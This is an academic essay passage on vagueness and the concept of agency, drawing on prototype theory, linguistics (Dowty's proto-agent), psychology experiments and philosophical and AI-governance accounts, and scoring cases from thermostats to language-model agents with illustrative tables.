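Two people can agree on all the facts about hiking and darts and still disagree about which is a sport. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, use this example to separate disagreement about which criteria matter from disagreement about how much of a criterion is enough. If everyone thinks sports require physical effort and people differ only about how much, anyone who accepts darts will also accept hiking, which takes more effort. But someone who cares about rules and competition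 may accept darts and reject hiking. So when one person accepts only hiking and another accepts only darts, a difference in thresholds can't explain their disagreement.

Verheyen and Storms asked 250 students about eight categories with 24 items each. For several categories, a statistical model identified groups of students who would rank the items differently. Within each group, students still differed in how demanding they were. Philosophers call disagreement about how much is enough "degree vagueness" and disagreement about what counts "criterial vagueness". In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) gives "intelligent" as an example of a word that leaves open both which qualities matter and how to combine them.

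The same person may also switch criteria. Verheyen and colleagues had 60 students classify 132 items twice, about a month apart. The second time, 73% of the students fitted a different group for at least one of the six categories. This figure may be too high, because the model puts each student in whichever of two groups fits better, so a student who fits both about equally well could switch after changing only a few answers. But people plausibly think of fish sometimes as a zoological category and sometimes as seafood.

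More facts about darts wouldn't resolve the disagreement over whether darts is a sport, because nobody is wrong about how much effort it takes. It can help to ask what the classification is for. A doctor who tells a patient to take up a sport has reason to give effort more weight, and a broadcaster planning a sports channel has reason to care about competition.

### Features that come apart

Sometimes nobody has had to decide how much each feature matters, because the features have always occurred together. In a footnote, Hampton cites the linguist George Lakoff's example of motherhood. A mother normally provides the egg, goes through pregnancy, gives birth, and nurses and raises the child. If one woman does all of these, she counts as the mother however they are weighted. With egg donation, surrogacy and adoption, different women may do different parts, and people who had always agreed about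 who was a mother may find they disagree about how much each part matters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a stranger example, in which someone cuts one head off a two-headed man. It is unclear whether this counts as decapitation, because it removes a head without leaving him headless. People never had to choose between these meanings in ordinary uses of "decapitate."

In a gray area, more facts can establish which features are present, but not which feature should decide the classification, unless they also reveal why the features usually go together. Whales have the shape and habitat of fish, but they breathe air and suckle their young. Zoologists had good reasons to give more weight to ancestry and anatomy than to shape. Those reasons came from discoveries about animals in general, and following one whale for longer would not have revealed them.

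### Open texture

In a 1945 paper called *Verifiability*, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann pointed out that a word can have unclear cases even if nobody has ever hesitated to use it. Suppose a creature looks and behaves like a cat, then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after it dies. Is it an extraordinary cat, or not a cat at all? People's past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle this, because they never considered such creatures. Waismann called this possibility "open texture". He held that more accurate rules can remedy ordinary vagueness but can't eliminate open texture, because nobody can anticipate everything that might happen. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later applied the idea to statutes.

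The scoring formula may not include the feature that makes an unforeseen case puzzling. Égré describes a similar problem for an image classifier trained on pictures of plants. If two labels get nearly equal probabilities, the picture is a borderline case between two known classes. If even the most probable label gets a very low probability, the picture may not belong to any class the classifier has learned.

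More facts about the gigantic cat would not settle what to call it. Someone has to decide, and the decision can be better or worse even though it is not a discovery. The International Astronomical Union made this kind of decision in 2006, when it required planets to have cleared the neighbourhood around their orbits. Pluto no longer counted as a planet under that definition, although Pluto itself had not changed.

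### Scoring the six test cases

A numerical example shows how gray areas depend on the threshold and the weights. The table below gives each of the six test cases a value from 0 to 1 on six features of agency, with weights in brackets. A value of ½ means that the system has the feature only in a limited form or that people dispute whether it has the feature. The values and weights are invented for illustration.

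| | Acts on its surroundings (4) | Adjusts to results (4) | Reaches an outcome by different routes (4) | Compares options by their consequences (4) | Responds to reasons (2) | Keeps itself going (2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Bacterium | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Chess program | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Corporation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
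| Language model without tools | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 9 |
| Language-model agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 15 |

With a threshold of 10, the bacterium, the chess program, the corporation and the language-model agent are agents, and the other two systems aren't. If we lower the threshold to 9, the language model without tools becomes an agent, and at 8 the thermostat does too. If we raise it to 13, the bacterium is no longer an agent, and at 16 only the corporation is. Moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the systems, so on these weights anyone who counts the thermostat as an agent has to count all six.

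The weights can change while the threshold stays at 10. A biologist might give self-maintenance a weight of 8, acting on one's surroundings 4, and the other features 2 each. A philosopher who thinks agents must act for reasons might give responding to reasons 8, comparing options 4, and the others 2 each.

| | Original weights | Biologist's weights | Philosopher's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 8 | 6 | 4 |
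| Bacterium | 12 | 15 | 7 |
| Chess program | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Corporation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Language model without tools | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Language-model agent | 15 | 10 | 12 |

The verdicts on the bacterium and the chess program depend on the weights, as does which of the two ranks higher. The other four verdicts hold. With the biologist's weights, though, the language-model agent only just passes, and a threshold of 11 would exclude it. The corporation scores at least 12 even if we give it no credit for responding to reasons, on the grounds that only its officers do that.

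Some comparisons hold whatever weights the features are given, as long as none is negative. The bacterium scores at least as high as the thermostat on every feature, so its total can never be lower. The same holds for the language-model agent and the language model without tools. So someone who calls the thermostat an agent but not the bacterium must disagree with the entries in the table or be relying on a feature that isn't in it.

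The entries matter as much as the weights. If researchers found that the language model without tools compares options by their consequences and can reach an outcome by different routes, its original score would rise from 9 to 13. If they found that it did neither, the score would fall to 5. Further research could therefore settle this verdict, at least for someone who accepts the original weights and a threshold of 10, but it could not settle whose weights the biologist and the philosopher should use.

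### Theories of vagueness

Philosophers disagree about what is true of a borderline case once all the relevant facts are known. They usually approach the question through the sorites paradox. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But if we repeat that step often enough, we have to conclude that a single grain is a heap. A similar series could lead from a language-model agent to a thermostat, with each step removing one tiny ability.

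On the **degrees-of-truth** view, a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1, so we ask to what degree a system is an agent. Each time we take away a grain, "this is a heap" becomes slightly less true, and the small losses add up. If we use Hampton's curve with L = 6 and H = 14 to assign degrees, "the bacterium is an agent" is true to degree 0.875 on the original weights, and "the language model without tools is an agent" to degree 0.28.

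One difficulty is how to combine such statements. By the rule from the pet fish problem, which takes the lower degree, "the language model is an agent and it isn't" would be true to degree 0.28, though it looks like a contradiction. Hampton replies that people can often make sense of sentences like this. For example, an office where someone secretly sleeps is in one way a dwelling and in another way not. The usual rule for "or", which takes the higher degree, does worse. In one of his experiments, 60% of people counted mushrooms as vegetables and nobody counted them as fruit, but everyone put them under "fruits or vegetables".

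Hampton also warns against treating the percentage of people who put something in a category as its degree of membership. If 60% of people say that chess is a sport, everyone may be unsure, or 60% may be certain that it is and the rest certain that it isn't. A single number also doesn't show why a system is borderline. The chess program and the language model without tools both score 9 on the philosopher's weights, but the language model gets 4 of its points for responding to reasons, and the chess program gets none for that.

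**Supervaluation.** Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable ways of making "agent" precise are the three sets of weights with a threshold of 10. Then "is an agent" is true of the corporation and the language-model agent, false of the thermostat and the language model without tools, and neither true nor false of the chess program. But "either the chess program is an agent or it isn't" is still true, and so is "if the thermostat is an agent, the bacterium is too".

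The results depend on which thresholds we count as acceptable. If 9 and 11 are acceptable as well, the corporation is still an agent and the thermostat still isn't, but none of the other four cases has a definite answer. The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable thresholds is itself vague. Supervaluationists also have to say that some grain makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap, because this is true however we make "heap" precise, but they deny that it is true of any particular grain.

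Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries, but that we can't know where they are. On this view, a single grain can make the difference between a heap and a non-heap. Watson (2026) describes two common objections. One is that tolerance of tiny changes seems to be part of what vague words mean, and the other is that sharp boundaries between, say, boys and men are hard to believe in. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of epistemicism, argues that someone who guessed the boundary correctly would be right only by luck, and so wouldn't know it. If epistemicism is correct, every system either is an agent or isn't, including the language model without tools.

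Hampton objects that epistemicists can't explain how a word like "tall" became attached to one exact height. The objection is more serious for "agent", because people's use of the word would have to determine exact weights as well as an exact threshold. Supervaluation seems the most useful of the three here, even if it isn't the correct theory of truth, because it identifies which verdicts hold despite disagreement over the weights.

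All three theories allow that we could know everything relevant about a system and still be unable to say whether it is an agent. But we could easily decide too early that a case is a matter of definition, and so stop looking for an answer that exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a snake's tail begins where its ribs end, even though "where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds like a question with no answer.

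### In-between believing

Mental concepts have gray areas too. In *In-Between Believing* (2001), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that sometimes there is no yes-or-no answer to whether a person believes something. For example, a woman might gradually forget her college roommate's surname. For years she can say it immediately. Later she recalls it only on some days, or recognizes it on a list but can't produce it, and eventually she can't recall or recognize it at all. It's hard to accept that she stopped believing this was his name on one particular day.

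Schwitzgebel's explanation resembles a prototype account. He holds that to believe something is to fit a stereotype closely enough, a set of typical tendencies to act, think and feel. In a gray area, a person has some of these tendencies and lacks others. Once we have described which ones they have, there is no further fact about whether they really believe it.

In a later paper he discusses Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but whose spontaneous reactions to her students suggest otherwise. Calling her 60% confident in that claim, as someone might be that it will rain, would misdescribe her, because she argues for it with confidence while her reactions remain biased. A single score can misdescribe a borderline agent in the same way.

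Some philosophers think that believing something means having a sentence-like representation of it stored in the mind. They can reply that the surname is either stored or not, and that the woman merely has trouble retrieving it. This is a reasonable account of forgetting, but it doesn't work as well for Juliet. It isn't clear what we would add to a description of how she argues and reacts by saying that she has stored two contradictory beliefs.

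On many accounts, agents act on their beliefs and desires. If in-between cases of believing exist, then on these accounts a system whose beliefs are all in-between cases would be a borderline agent, however precise the rest of the definition is.

### Are concepts with gray areas useless?

A concept with no clear boundary can still be informative, because most of its instances may be nowhere near the boundary. People can tell noon from midnight despite twilight. Verheyen and colleagues chose mostly borderline items for their experiment, yet all 60 students gave the same answers in both sessions about trout, tennis and hammers.

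Vague words can also be informative without ruling anything out. In Égré's example, hearing that Safia is tall doesn't rule out any exact height, but it makes greater heights more likely. Hampton adds that flexible boundaries are useful when the world changes. People learn a concept mainly from its clear cases, so they can adjust its boundaries without losing track of what they are talking about.

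This is a good answer to the general objection, but a clear verdict on corporations doesn't help anyone classify a chess program. If most of the cases people need to decide are in the gray area, people may have to draw a boundary themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging such boundaries by how simple and fruitful they are, and by how much existing usage they preserve. A biologist who studies the origin of life has to consider whether a system keeps itself going, but a hospital deciding which of its programs need a human supervisor could reasonably ignore that question.

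## Is the everyday concept of an agent built around a prototype?

English speakers seldom use the word "agent" outside phrases like "travel agent" and "secret agent". But whenever they say something like "Ana opened the door", they distinguish someone who does something from the thing she does it to. Linguists call these roles Agent and Patient. The Agent role is probably the closest thing in everyday thought to the philosophers' concept of an agent, so it is a good place to look for a prototype. However, Rissman and Majid (2019) warn in *Thematic roles* that the role and the word are only loosely connected.

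### Dowty's proto-agent

Linguists have long tried to define the Agent role, and they still disagree about whether Agents have to be alive or act intentionally. Elisabetta Ježek lists awkward cases, including the wind, chemical agents, and software that runs by itself once someone has started it.

In 1991 the linguist David Dowty replaced the definition with a cluster of properties, which he called the Agent Proto-Role. Levin (2019), in *On Dowty’s ‘Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection’*, gives the list. A participant in an event is more agent-like the more of these properties it has:

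- it takes part in the event volitionally, that is, by its own choice;
- it is sentient, or perceives something;
- it causes an event or a change in another participant;
- it moves relative to another participant;
- it exists independently of the event.

Dowty put the last property in brackets because he wasn't sure it belonged. He drew up a matching list for patients. A participant is patient-like if, for example, it changes state, another participant affects it, or it stays still while another participant moves.

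The purpose of the lists was to explain grammar. According to Dowty's rule, the participant with the most proto-agent properties becomes the subject of the sentence, and the one with the most proto-patient properties becomes the object. Here is a rough count for opening a door:

| | Ana | The wind | The key | The door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes part volitionally | yes | no | no | no |
| Is sentient | yes | no | no | no |
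| Causes a change in another participant | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Moves relative to another participant | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Exists independently of the event | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The table counts the door's swing only as the change it undergoes. If we also counted the swing as movement, the door would have 2 proto-agent properties, still the lowest total. In a sentence about Ana, the key and the door, Ana has the most proto-agent properties and the door has the most proto-patient ones, so we say "Ana opened the door with the key". If we leave Ana out, the key has more proto-agent properties than the door, and we can say "The key opened the door". "The wind opened the door" works the same way.

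Strictly, Dowty counts only the properties that the verb's meaning guarantees in every use. Since keys and gusts of wind can open doors, "open" doesn't guarantee that its subject is sentient or acts volitionally, even when the subject is Ana. It does guarantee that the subject causes a change in the door, which is enough to give the subject more agent properties than the door. Other verbs guarantee more. Suozzi, Lebani and Maggiolini (2025), in *What Makes an Agent an Agent?*, point out that in Italian, as in English, poison can kill someone but can't murder them, because "murder" requires a subject who acts volitionally.

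In Dowty's account, the choice of a verb's subject depends on how many proto-agent properties each participant has, regardless of which ones they are. The subject of "fear" is sentient and the subject of "enter" moves relative to something else, but the two need not share any proto-agent property except independent existence. If two participants have about the same number, either can be the subject, which is how Dowty explains why English has both "Ana fears the dog" and "The dog frightens Ana".

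Dowty took the idea of a prototype from Rosch, but he chose his properties himself, by looking for parts of verb meanings that affect grammar, and gave them equal weight. Rosch and Mervis had taken their attributes and weights from people's descriptions of things. Dowty's properties also differ in describing the role that something plays in an event, so Ana can be an agent when she opens a door and a patient when the door hits her.

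His rule has no threshold either, because a subject only needs more proto-agent properties than the other participant. A thermostat can be the subject of "The thermostat turned on the heating" because it causes a change and the heating doesn't. We can't infer from this sentence that the thermostat pursues a goal.

Equal weights are hard to justify when the properties overlap. Levin notes that only sentient things can act volitionally, so anything that acts volitionally gets a second point for sentience. William Croft and Carol Tenny also asked why these properties should go together, the same question that Medin's experiments raised about feature lists in general. Anthony Davis and Jean-Pierre Koenig suggest that the proto-agent properties go together because they may all reduce to control over how the situation unfolds. If they are right, the list describes signs of one underlying property,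 and "agent" in this sense might have a short definition. But then a key that opens a door would have to count as controlling the situation, which seems wrong.

### How people rate subjects and objects

In *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006), Kako tested whether ordinary speakers associate Dowty's properties with subjects and objects. He turned the properties into plain questions, such as how likely it was that the subject chose to be involved or was aware of being involved, and people answered on a seven-point scale. They rated subjects as more agent-like than objects, and objects as more patient-like than subjects. They showed the same pattern with nonsense sentences such as "The rom mecked the zarg". Their ratings of subjects and objects didn't differ on properties that have nothing to do with grammar, such as being liquid.

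Because "rom" is a made-up word, people must have inferred that the rom was agent-like from its position in the sentence. In 2015 Drew Reisinger and colleagues collected similar ratings for thousands of real sentences. Most of Dowty's properties again distinguished subjects from objects, but movement did not.

Kako's results raise the possibility that anything seems more like an agent when it is the subject of a sentence. If so, "The program deleted the files" might make a program seem to have chosen to delete them. Suozzi and colleagues tested how far this effect goes with familiar tools. They wrote 39 pairs of Italian sentences, such as "The fisherman caught the fish with a net" and "The net caught the fish". Ninety-three Italian speakers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how far each participant had five properties. These are the average ratings for four of them:

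| | Person as subject | Tool as subject | Tool after "with" | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to be involved | 81 | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| Was aware of taking part | 85 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Caused a change | 85 | 82 | 67 | 55 |
| Was changed | 36 | 26 | 30 | 70 |

Making a tool the subject of a sentence did not make it seem any more aware or willing. People know that nets don't choose anything. But tools in subject position scored about as high as people did on being a cause.

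Suozzi and colleagues conclude that being in subject position makes a tool seem more of a cause, because tools scored only 67 when they came after "with". But the wording of the questions alone could explain the difference. For tools in subject position, people rated how much the tool changed the patient, such as the fish. For tools after "with", a different group rated how much the tool caused a change "in the sentence", which is a much vaguer question.

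This explanation can't account for the large gap in volition and awareness between people and tools, since the wording of those questions stayed the same. But nobody doubted that nets lack awareness, so a harder test would use subjects whose awareness people dispute. One of the 39 pairs included "The computer changed the picture", but the published averages combine the computer with the nets and axes.

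### Experiencers

Some subjects, such as María in "María had fun", are sentient but don't cause a change in anyone else. Linguists often give María a third role, Experiencer. If Dowty is right, she should count as a less typical agent instead.

Sánchez-López, Isasi-Isasmendi and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Agent Preference Hypothesis Through Experiencers*, tested this with two groups of 30 Spanish speakers. Both groups read sentences that differed only in the verb. For example, during an exam a driver made an effort (agent), was surprised (experiencer) or became disoriented (patient). A camera tracked one group's eyes as they read, and scalp electrodes recorded the other group's brain activity.

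Earlier studies found that people tend to assume the first noun in a sentence is an agent. When the verb shows that it is a patient, the brain produces a larger N400. The N400 is an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after a word, and it tends to be larger when the word is harder to fit with what came before. In the new experiment, the N400 was larger for patients than for agents or experiencers. It didn't differ between agents and experiencers, which suggests that readers didn't have to revise that assumption when the first noun turned out to be an experiencer.

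The eye-movement results were less consistent. Readers spent about 49 milliseconds longer on the verb in agent sentences than in patient sentences, and about 17 milliseconds longer in experiencer sentences, though the second difference could easily be zero. The order changed on the next few words, where readers spent 37 milliseconds longer before moving on in agent sentences than in patient sentences, and 70 milliseconds longer in experiencer sentences. Sánchez-López and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that readers take longer to recognize experiencers as agents because they are less typical ones.

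That interpretation is plausible, but it depends on taking longer reading times as a sign that readers pay more attention to agents, when they usually mean that a sentence is harder. The brain responses are better evidence that experiencers belong with agents, but they don't favour Dowty's theory over every rival. For example, the linguist Robert Van Valin also groups agents and experiencers together, in a broad role called "actor", without dividing that role into a list of properties.

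### Learning the category from pictures

If people use the Agent role in nearly every sentence, we might expect them to notice it easily. Two psychologists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested this with cartoons in which one human-like figure did something to another, such as kicking or hugging it. A red dot marked the agent in half of the pictures and the patient in the other half.

In the first experiment, 42 students sorted 24 of these pictures into two piles, in three different ways. Nearly all of them at some point separated helpful actions from harmful ones, but only 52% ever separated agents from patients. When the experimenter showed the remaining students piles of agents and patients, half of them couldn't say what the difference was.

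Even with feedback, many people could not describe the difference between agents and patients. In three further experiments, a total of 473 people sorted 24 pictures one at a time and learned after each one whether they were right. Between 58% and 66% could then describe the difference, and most of the others were still guessing. When the experimenters taught the difference between friendly and hostile scenes the same way, 86% could describe it.

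The people who did learn the categories then sorted new pictures without feedback. The best predictor of their performance was how much more one figure seemed to have chosen the interaction than the other. A bigger difference made people more accurate, more confident or faster in eight of the nine analyses. How much the figures moved had no effect. Because no sentence told people which figure was the subject, this is some of the best evidence that the Agent role has a prototype and that choosing to act is near its centre.

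The results also suggest that asking people to define "agent" in a questionnaire might be a poor way to learn what concept they use. Many of these participants couldn't describe a distinction that they use whenever they talk about who did what to whom. However, both figures in every scene looked human, so the pictures leave out the cases that people disagree about.

A defender of the classical theory can accept all these results. Perhaps an Agent is by definition someone who acts intentionally, and tools and the wind are merely causes that can be grammatical subjects. Armstrong and colleagues showed that even categories with clear definitions have better and worse examples, so graded performance doesn't rule out such a definition. The Italian ratings fit this view, because people and tools scored alike as causes and far apart on volition, but they also fit Dowty's view that tools have some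 of an agent's properties and lack others. Both views describe what people and keys do in the same way, and they differ mainly over whether a key is a poor example of an Agent or not an Agent at all.

### Is the category universal?

Rissman and Majid find strong evidence that people everywhere tend to distinguish agents from patients. Languages mark the difference, new sign languages soon develop ways to mark it, and infants seem sensitive to it before they have learned much grammar. Adults also see it very quickly. In an experiment by Alon Hafri and colleagues, English speakers saw a photograph of an event, such as a girl pushing a boy, for 37 milliseconds and could still say at better than chance who was doing the pushing.

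This doesn't establish that everyone has the same prototype. Rissman and Majid point out that researchers had mostly studied how roles differ, and had done few experiments like Rosch's on the structure within one role. Languages also differ over unusual agents. English allows "The stone broke the window", but many languages only allow living things to be the subject of such a sentence. Perhaps people everywhere have the same typical agent in mind, a person who intentionally acts on something else, and languages differ in how far they extend the role beyond it. The experiments on English, Italian and Spanish speakers can't settle this, because all three languages are related.

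### Seeing minds in shapes and machines

People can see something as an agent without words like "murder". In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described living things, usually people, who fought, chased each other and hid.

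The shapes had no goals, since Heider and Simmel had moved them to make the film. The students surely knew that they were looking at triangles, so their descriptions don't even show that they believed the triangles had minds, just as people who say that a car refuses to start are not claiming that it has a will. The film shows how little it takes for people to describe something as an agent, which is a reason not to treat such descriptions as evidence that a system has goals.

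In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which more than 2,000 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, an adult, God and a robot, on 18 mental capacities. Two dimensions accounted for almost all the differences between the characters. The researchers called one experience, which covered capacities such as hunger, fear and pain, and the other agency, which covered self-control, memory, planning and communication. People rated God high in agency and low in experience, the baby low in agency and high in experience, and the robot moderate in agency and very low in experience.

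In this survey, "agency" is a label for a group of ratings, and that group differs from Dowty's cluster. Dowty counts sentience and volition towards the same total, but people in the survey separated feeling from planning and self-control. Desire also fell under experience rather than agency, although many philosophers think that agents act on their desires.

The number of dimensions researchers find depends partly on the questions they ask. In 2017 Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman asked people to judge 40 capacities and found three groups, which they called body, heart and mind. Working towards a goal fell under "mind", with seeing and remembering, and people were fairly willing to grant such capacities to a robot. So people can think a machine works towards a goal without thinking it feels anything.

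Surveys about language models have found a similar division. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that about two thirds of 300 American adults thought ChatGPT might be conscious to at least some degree. In 2025 they and Jonathan Birch asked 410 people to rate a language model on a range of mental capacities, then let them revise their answers to questions after seeing its advice. The ratings fell into two groups: experience, such as emotions, and intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. People who rated the model higher on intelligence took its advice more often, while those who rated it higher on experience took it less often.

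Someone who says that a language model is an agent might therefore mean that it plans well, that it has feelings, or just that it causes things to happen, so researchers need to ask about each separately. The surveys asked about systems that answer questions, and people might rate a language-model agent that edits files and sends messages quite differently. Higher ratings for planning would help predict whether people trust such a system or blame it for mistakes, but they would not show whether it plans, because raters usually see only its output and know little about how it produces it.

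## Is agency a fixed set of conditions or a matter of degree on several dimensions?

Most philosophers and computer scientists who write about agency propose an account of what makes something an agent and check it against cases, rather than asking people to rate examples. Some accounts are classical definitions, and others list features that a system can have to varying degrees. Four of the six test cases are enough to compare them: the thermostat, the bacterium, the chess program and the corporation.

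### Beliefs and desires

The best-known philosophical definition of agency starts from intentional action. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces the modern debate to Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional when a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it. Ana can answer that question if she opened the door to let the cat in, but she has no reason to give if she bumped it open while sleepwalking.

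Donald Davidson then said that a reason of this kind consists of a desire, or some other attitude in favour of a result, and a belief that the action will help bring it about. The desire and belief must also cause the action. Ana may want both to let the cat in and to air the room, but her reason for opening the door is the one that made her do it. On this account, an agent is something that can act for reasons.

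Davidson himself saw that these conditions aren't sufficient. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His belief and desire caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. The belief and desire therefore have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying exactly what that way is. Other philosophers doubt that the conditions are even necessary. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives two of their examples: a person who jumps up to dance on hearing music and one who catches a falling object by reflex.

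The thermostat and the bacterium fail this definition, since the only explanation for what they do is a mechanism. The chess program is harder to classify. It plays a move because the move scores well, but people disagree about whether a score amounts to a belief that the move is good.

Fourie summarizes the long dispute over whether corporations have intentions of their own. Peter French argued that a corporation's internal decision structure, made up of an organizational chart and rules for making decisions, turns the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members. In his view, only the members have minds in which beliefs and intentions literally exist, so a corporation has intentions only in an "as if" sense.

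### States that represent and states that motivate

Christian List's definition is less demanding. An agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, and it can interact with its environment on the basis of both. For example, a company's accounts represent its situation, its business plan encodes its goals, and its staff act on both. List doesn't require consciousness, and he thinks suitably organized firms, courts and states really are agents, because social scientists couldn't make sense of their behaviour otherwise.

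The chess program also qualifies, as long as a chessboard counts as an environment. It stores the position, ranks possible positions by how good they are for its side, and moves accordingly. The bacterium is a less clear case. Its receptors chemically record the sugar concentration from a few seconds ago, and the bacterium keeps swimming if the concentration is now higher. One could call this a representation and a preference, or just a chemical reaction.

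The thermostat is the hardest case for List's definition. A metal strip inside it bends as the room warms up, and its dial is set to 20 degrees. If the bend represents the temperature and the dial setting is a motivational state, the thermostat is an agent. To exclude it, we need a stricter idea of representation, such as requiring that a system be able to use the same information for many different purposes. But systems can do that to different degrees, so List's definition has a gray area even though its form is classical.

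### The organization of a living thing

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde started from organisms instead. In 2009 they proposed three conditions, which Fourie describes as jointly necessary and sufficient:

- **Individuality.** The system determines its own boundary, so that an observer doesn't have to draw one.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system actively regulates its exchanges with its environment, and doesn't merely undergo them.
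- **Normativity.** There are better and worse ways for those exchanges to go, and the system's own conditions of existence set this standard.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, it swims toward food, and if it does these things badly, it dies. Barandiaran and colleagues think that even simple precursors of cells can be clear examples of agents.

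A thermostat meets at most the second condition. Its manufacturer set its boundary, and an engineer could just as well treat the boiler as part of it. Its owner chose its target of 20 degrees, and a cold room doesn't harm the thermostat. The chess program fails for similar reasons, because losing doesn't threaten its existence. The definition isn't restricted to living things, and the corporation comes closer to meeting it. It decides who belongs to it by hiring and firing, and it ceases to exist if it runs out of money. But the law determines much of its boundary, so whether it qualifies is open to dispute.

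| | Beliefs and desires (Davidson) | Representation and motivation (List) | Living organization (Barandiaran and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | disputed | no |
| Bacterium | no | disputed | yes |
| Chess program | disputed | yes | no |
| Corporation | disputed | yes | disputed |

More facts about bacteria wouldn't reconcile the first column with the third. Davidson wanted to explain what it is to do something on purpose, and Barandiaran and colleagues wanted to explain how even a very simple organism differs from a machine that merely reacts. Both distinctions are worth drawing. Perhaps each definition is right about its own subject, and the mistake is to assume that they describe the same thing because both use the word "agency".

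### Accounts that allow degrees

Writers on artificial intelligence have mostly preferred graded accounts. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders gave an early one, based on three characteristics of agents that Fourie describes as progressively more demanding. A system is interactive if it and its environment can affect each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside prompt, and adaptable if its experience can change the rules by which it responds. A basic thermostat is only interactive, while a chess program that keeps searching during its opponent's turn and learns from its games has all three.

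Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They list four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how;
- directness of impact, the degree to which it affects the world without a human in between;
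- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if it had a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and compiles the document. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest itself.

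Chan and colleagues also say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because their actions affect only the product they are making. This is hard to reconcile with a graded account, on which a welding robot should have a little agency because it acts directly on the world and behaves as if it had an objective.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI agents along four dimensions, as systems capable of increasingly complex (goal complexity) and impactful (efficacy) goal-directed action, across multiple domains (generality) and with limited external control (autonomy). They divide each dimension into levels. At the lowest level of autonomy, for instance, a system can act only as the person in charge of it dictates. They adapted the autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Their aim is practical, since a regulator who ignores such differences may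 apply the same rules to a program that carries out a fixed routine and to one that decides for itself what to do next.

### Five dimensions and four profiles

The philosopher Leonard Dung offers the most detailed scheme. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, he defines a system's agency profile as its position on five dimensions.

A system is minimally goal-directed if it seeks out certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them against disturbance. It is highly goal-directed if it works out the expected value of its possible actions and picks the best.

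A system has minimal **autonomy** if it can start behaving without someone activating it, as an animal can but a television can't. High autonomy also requires it to rely more on what it learns than on what its designer built in.

**Efficacy** is how far a system can affect the world without help. A system has no efficacy if a human must act on its output, low efficacy if it acts in a virtual world or under supervision, and high efficacy if it acts on the physical world unaided.

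**Planning** requires the system to have learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because they lead to others. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.

**Intentionality** is the ability to act for reasons, in roughly the traditional philosophical sense. Dung thinks a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them.

Here is how the four cases are classified, with a number for each level. The chess program learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, and it plays online. Dung classifies chess engines and all living things as at least minimally goal-directed, but most of the entries come from applying the definitions to these cases.

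| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | minimal (1) | minimal (1) | high (2) | none (0) | none (0) |
| Bacterium | minimal (1) | minimal (1) | high (2) | none (0) | none (0) |
| Chess program | high (2) | minimal (1) | low (1) | minimal (1) | none (0) |
| Corporation | high (2) | high (2) | high (2) | high (2) | disputed (1) |

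The thermostat heats the room without help, so it scores high on efficacy, which measures independence from helpers rather than the size of the effect. The corporation is autonomous only if its officers count as parts of it rather than as outside help. The chess program's score for planning depends on how it acquired its skill. If programmers had written all its rules by hand, it would score zero even if it looked twenty moves ahead, because Dung doesn't count planning that is entirely hard-wired.

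The thermostat and the bacterium have the same profile. A finer scale might separate them, since a bacterium seeks out some chemicals and avoids others, while a thermostat responds only to temperature. But none of the five dimensions covers the difference that matters most to Barandiaran and colleagues, which is that a bacterium keeps itself in existence. A profile gives more information than a yes or no, but only about the features its author chose to include.

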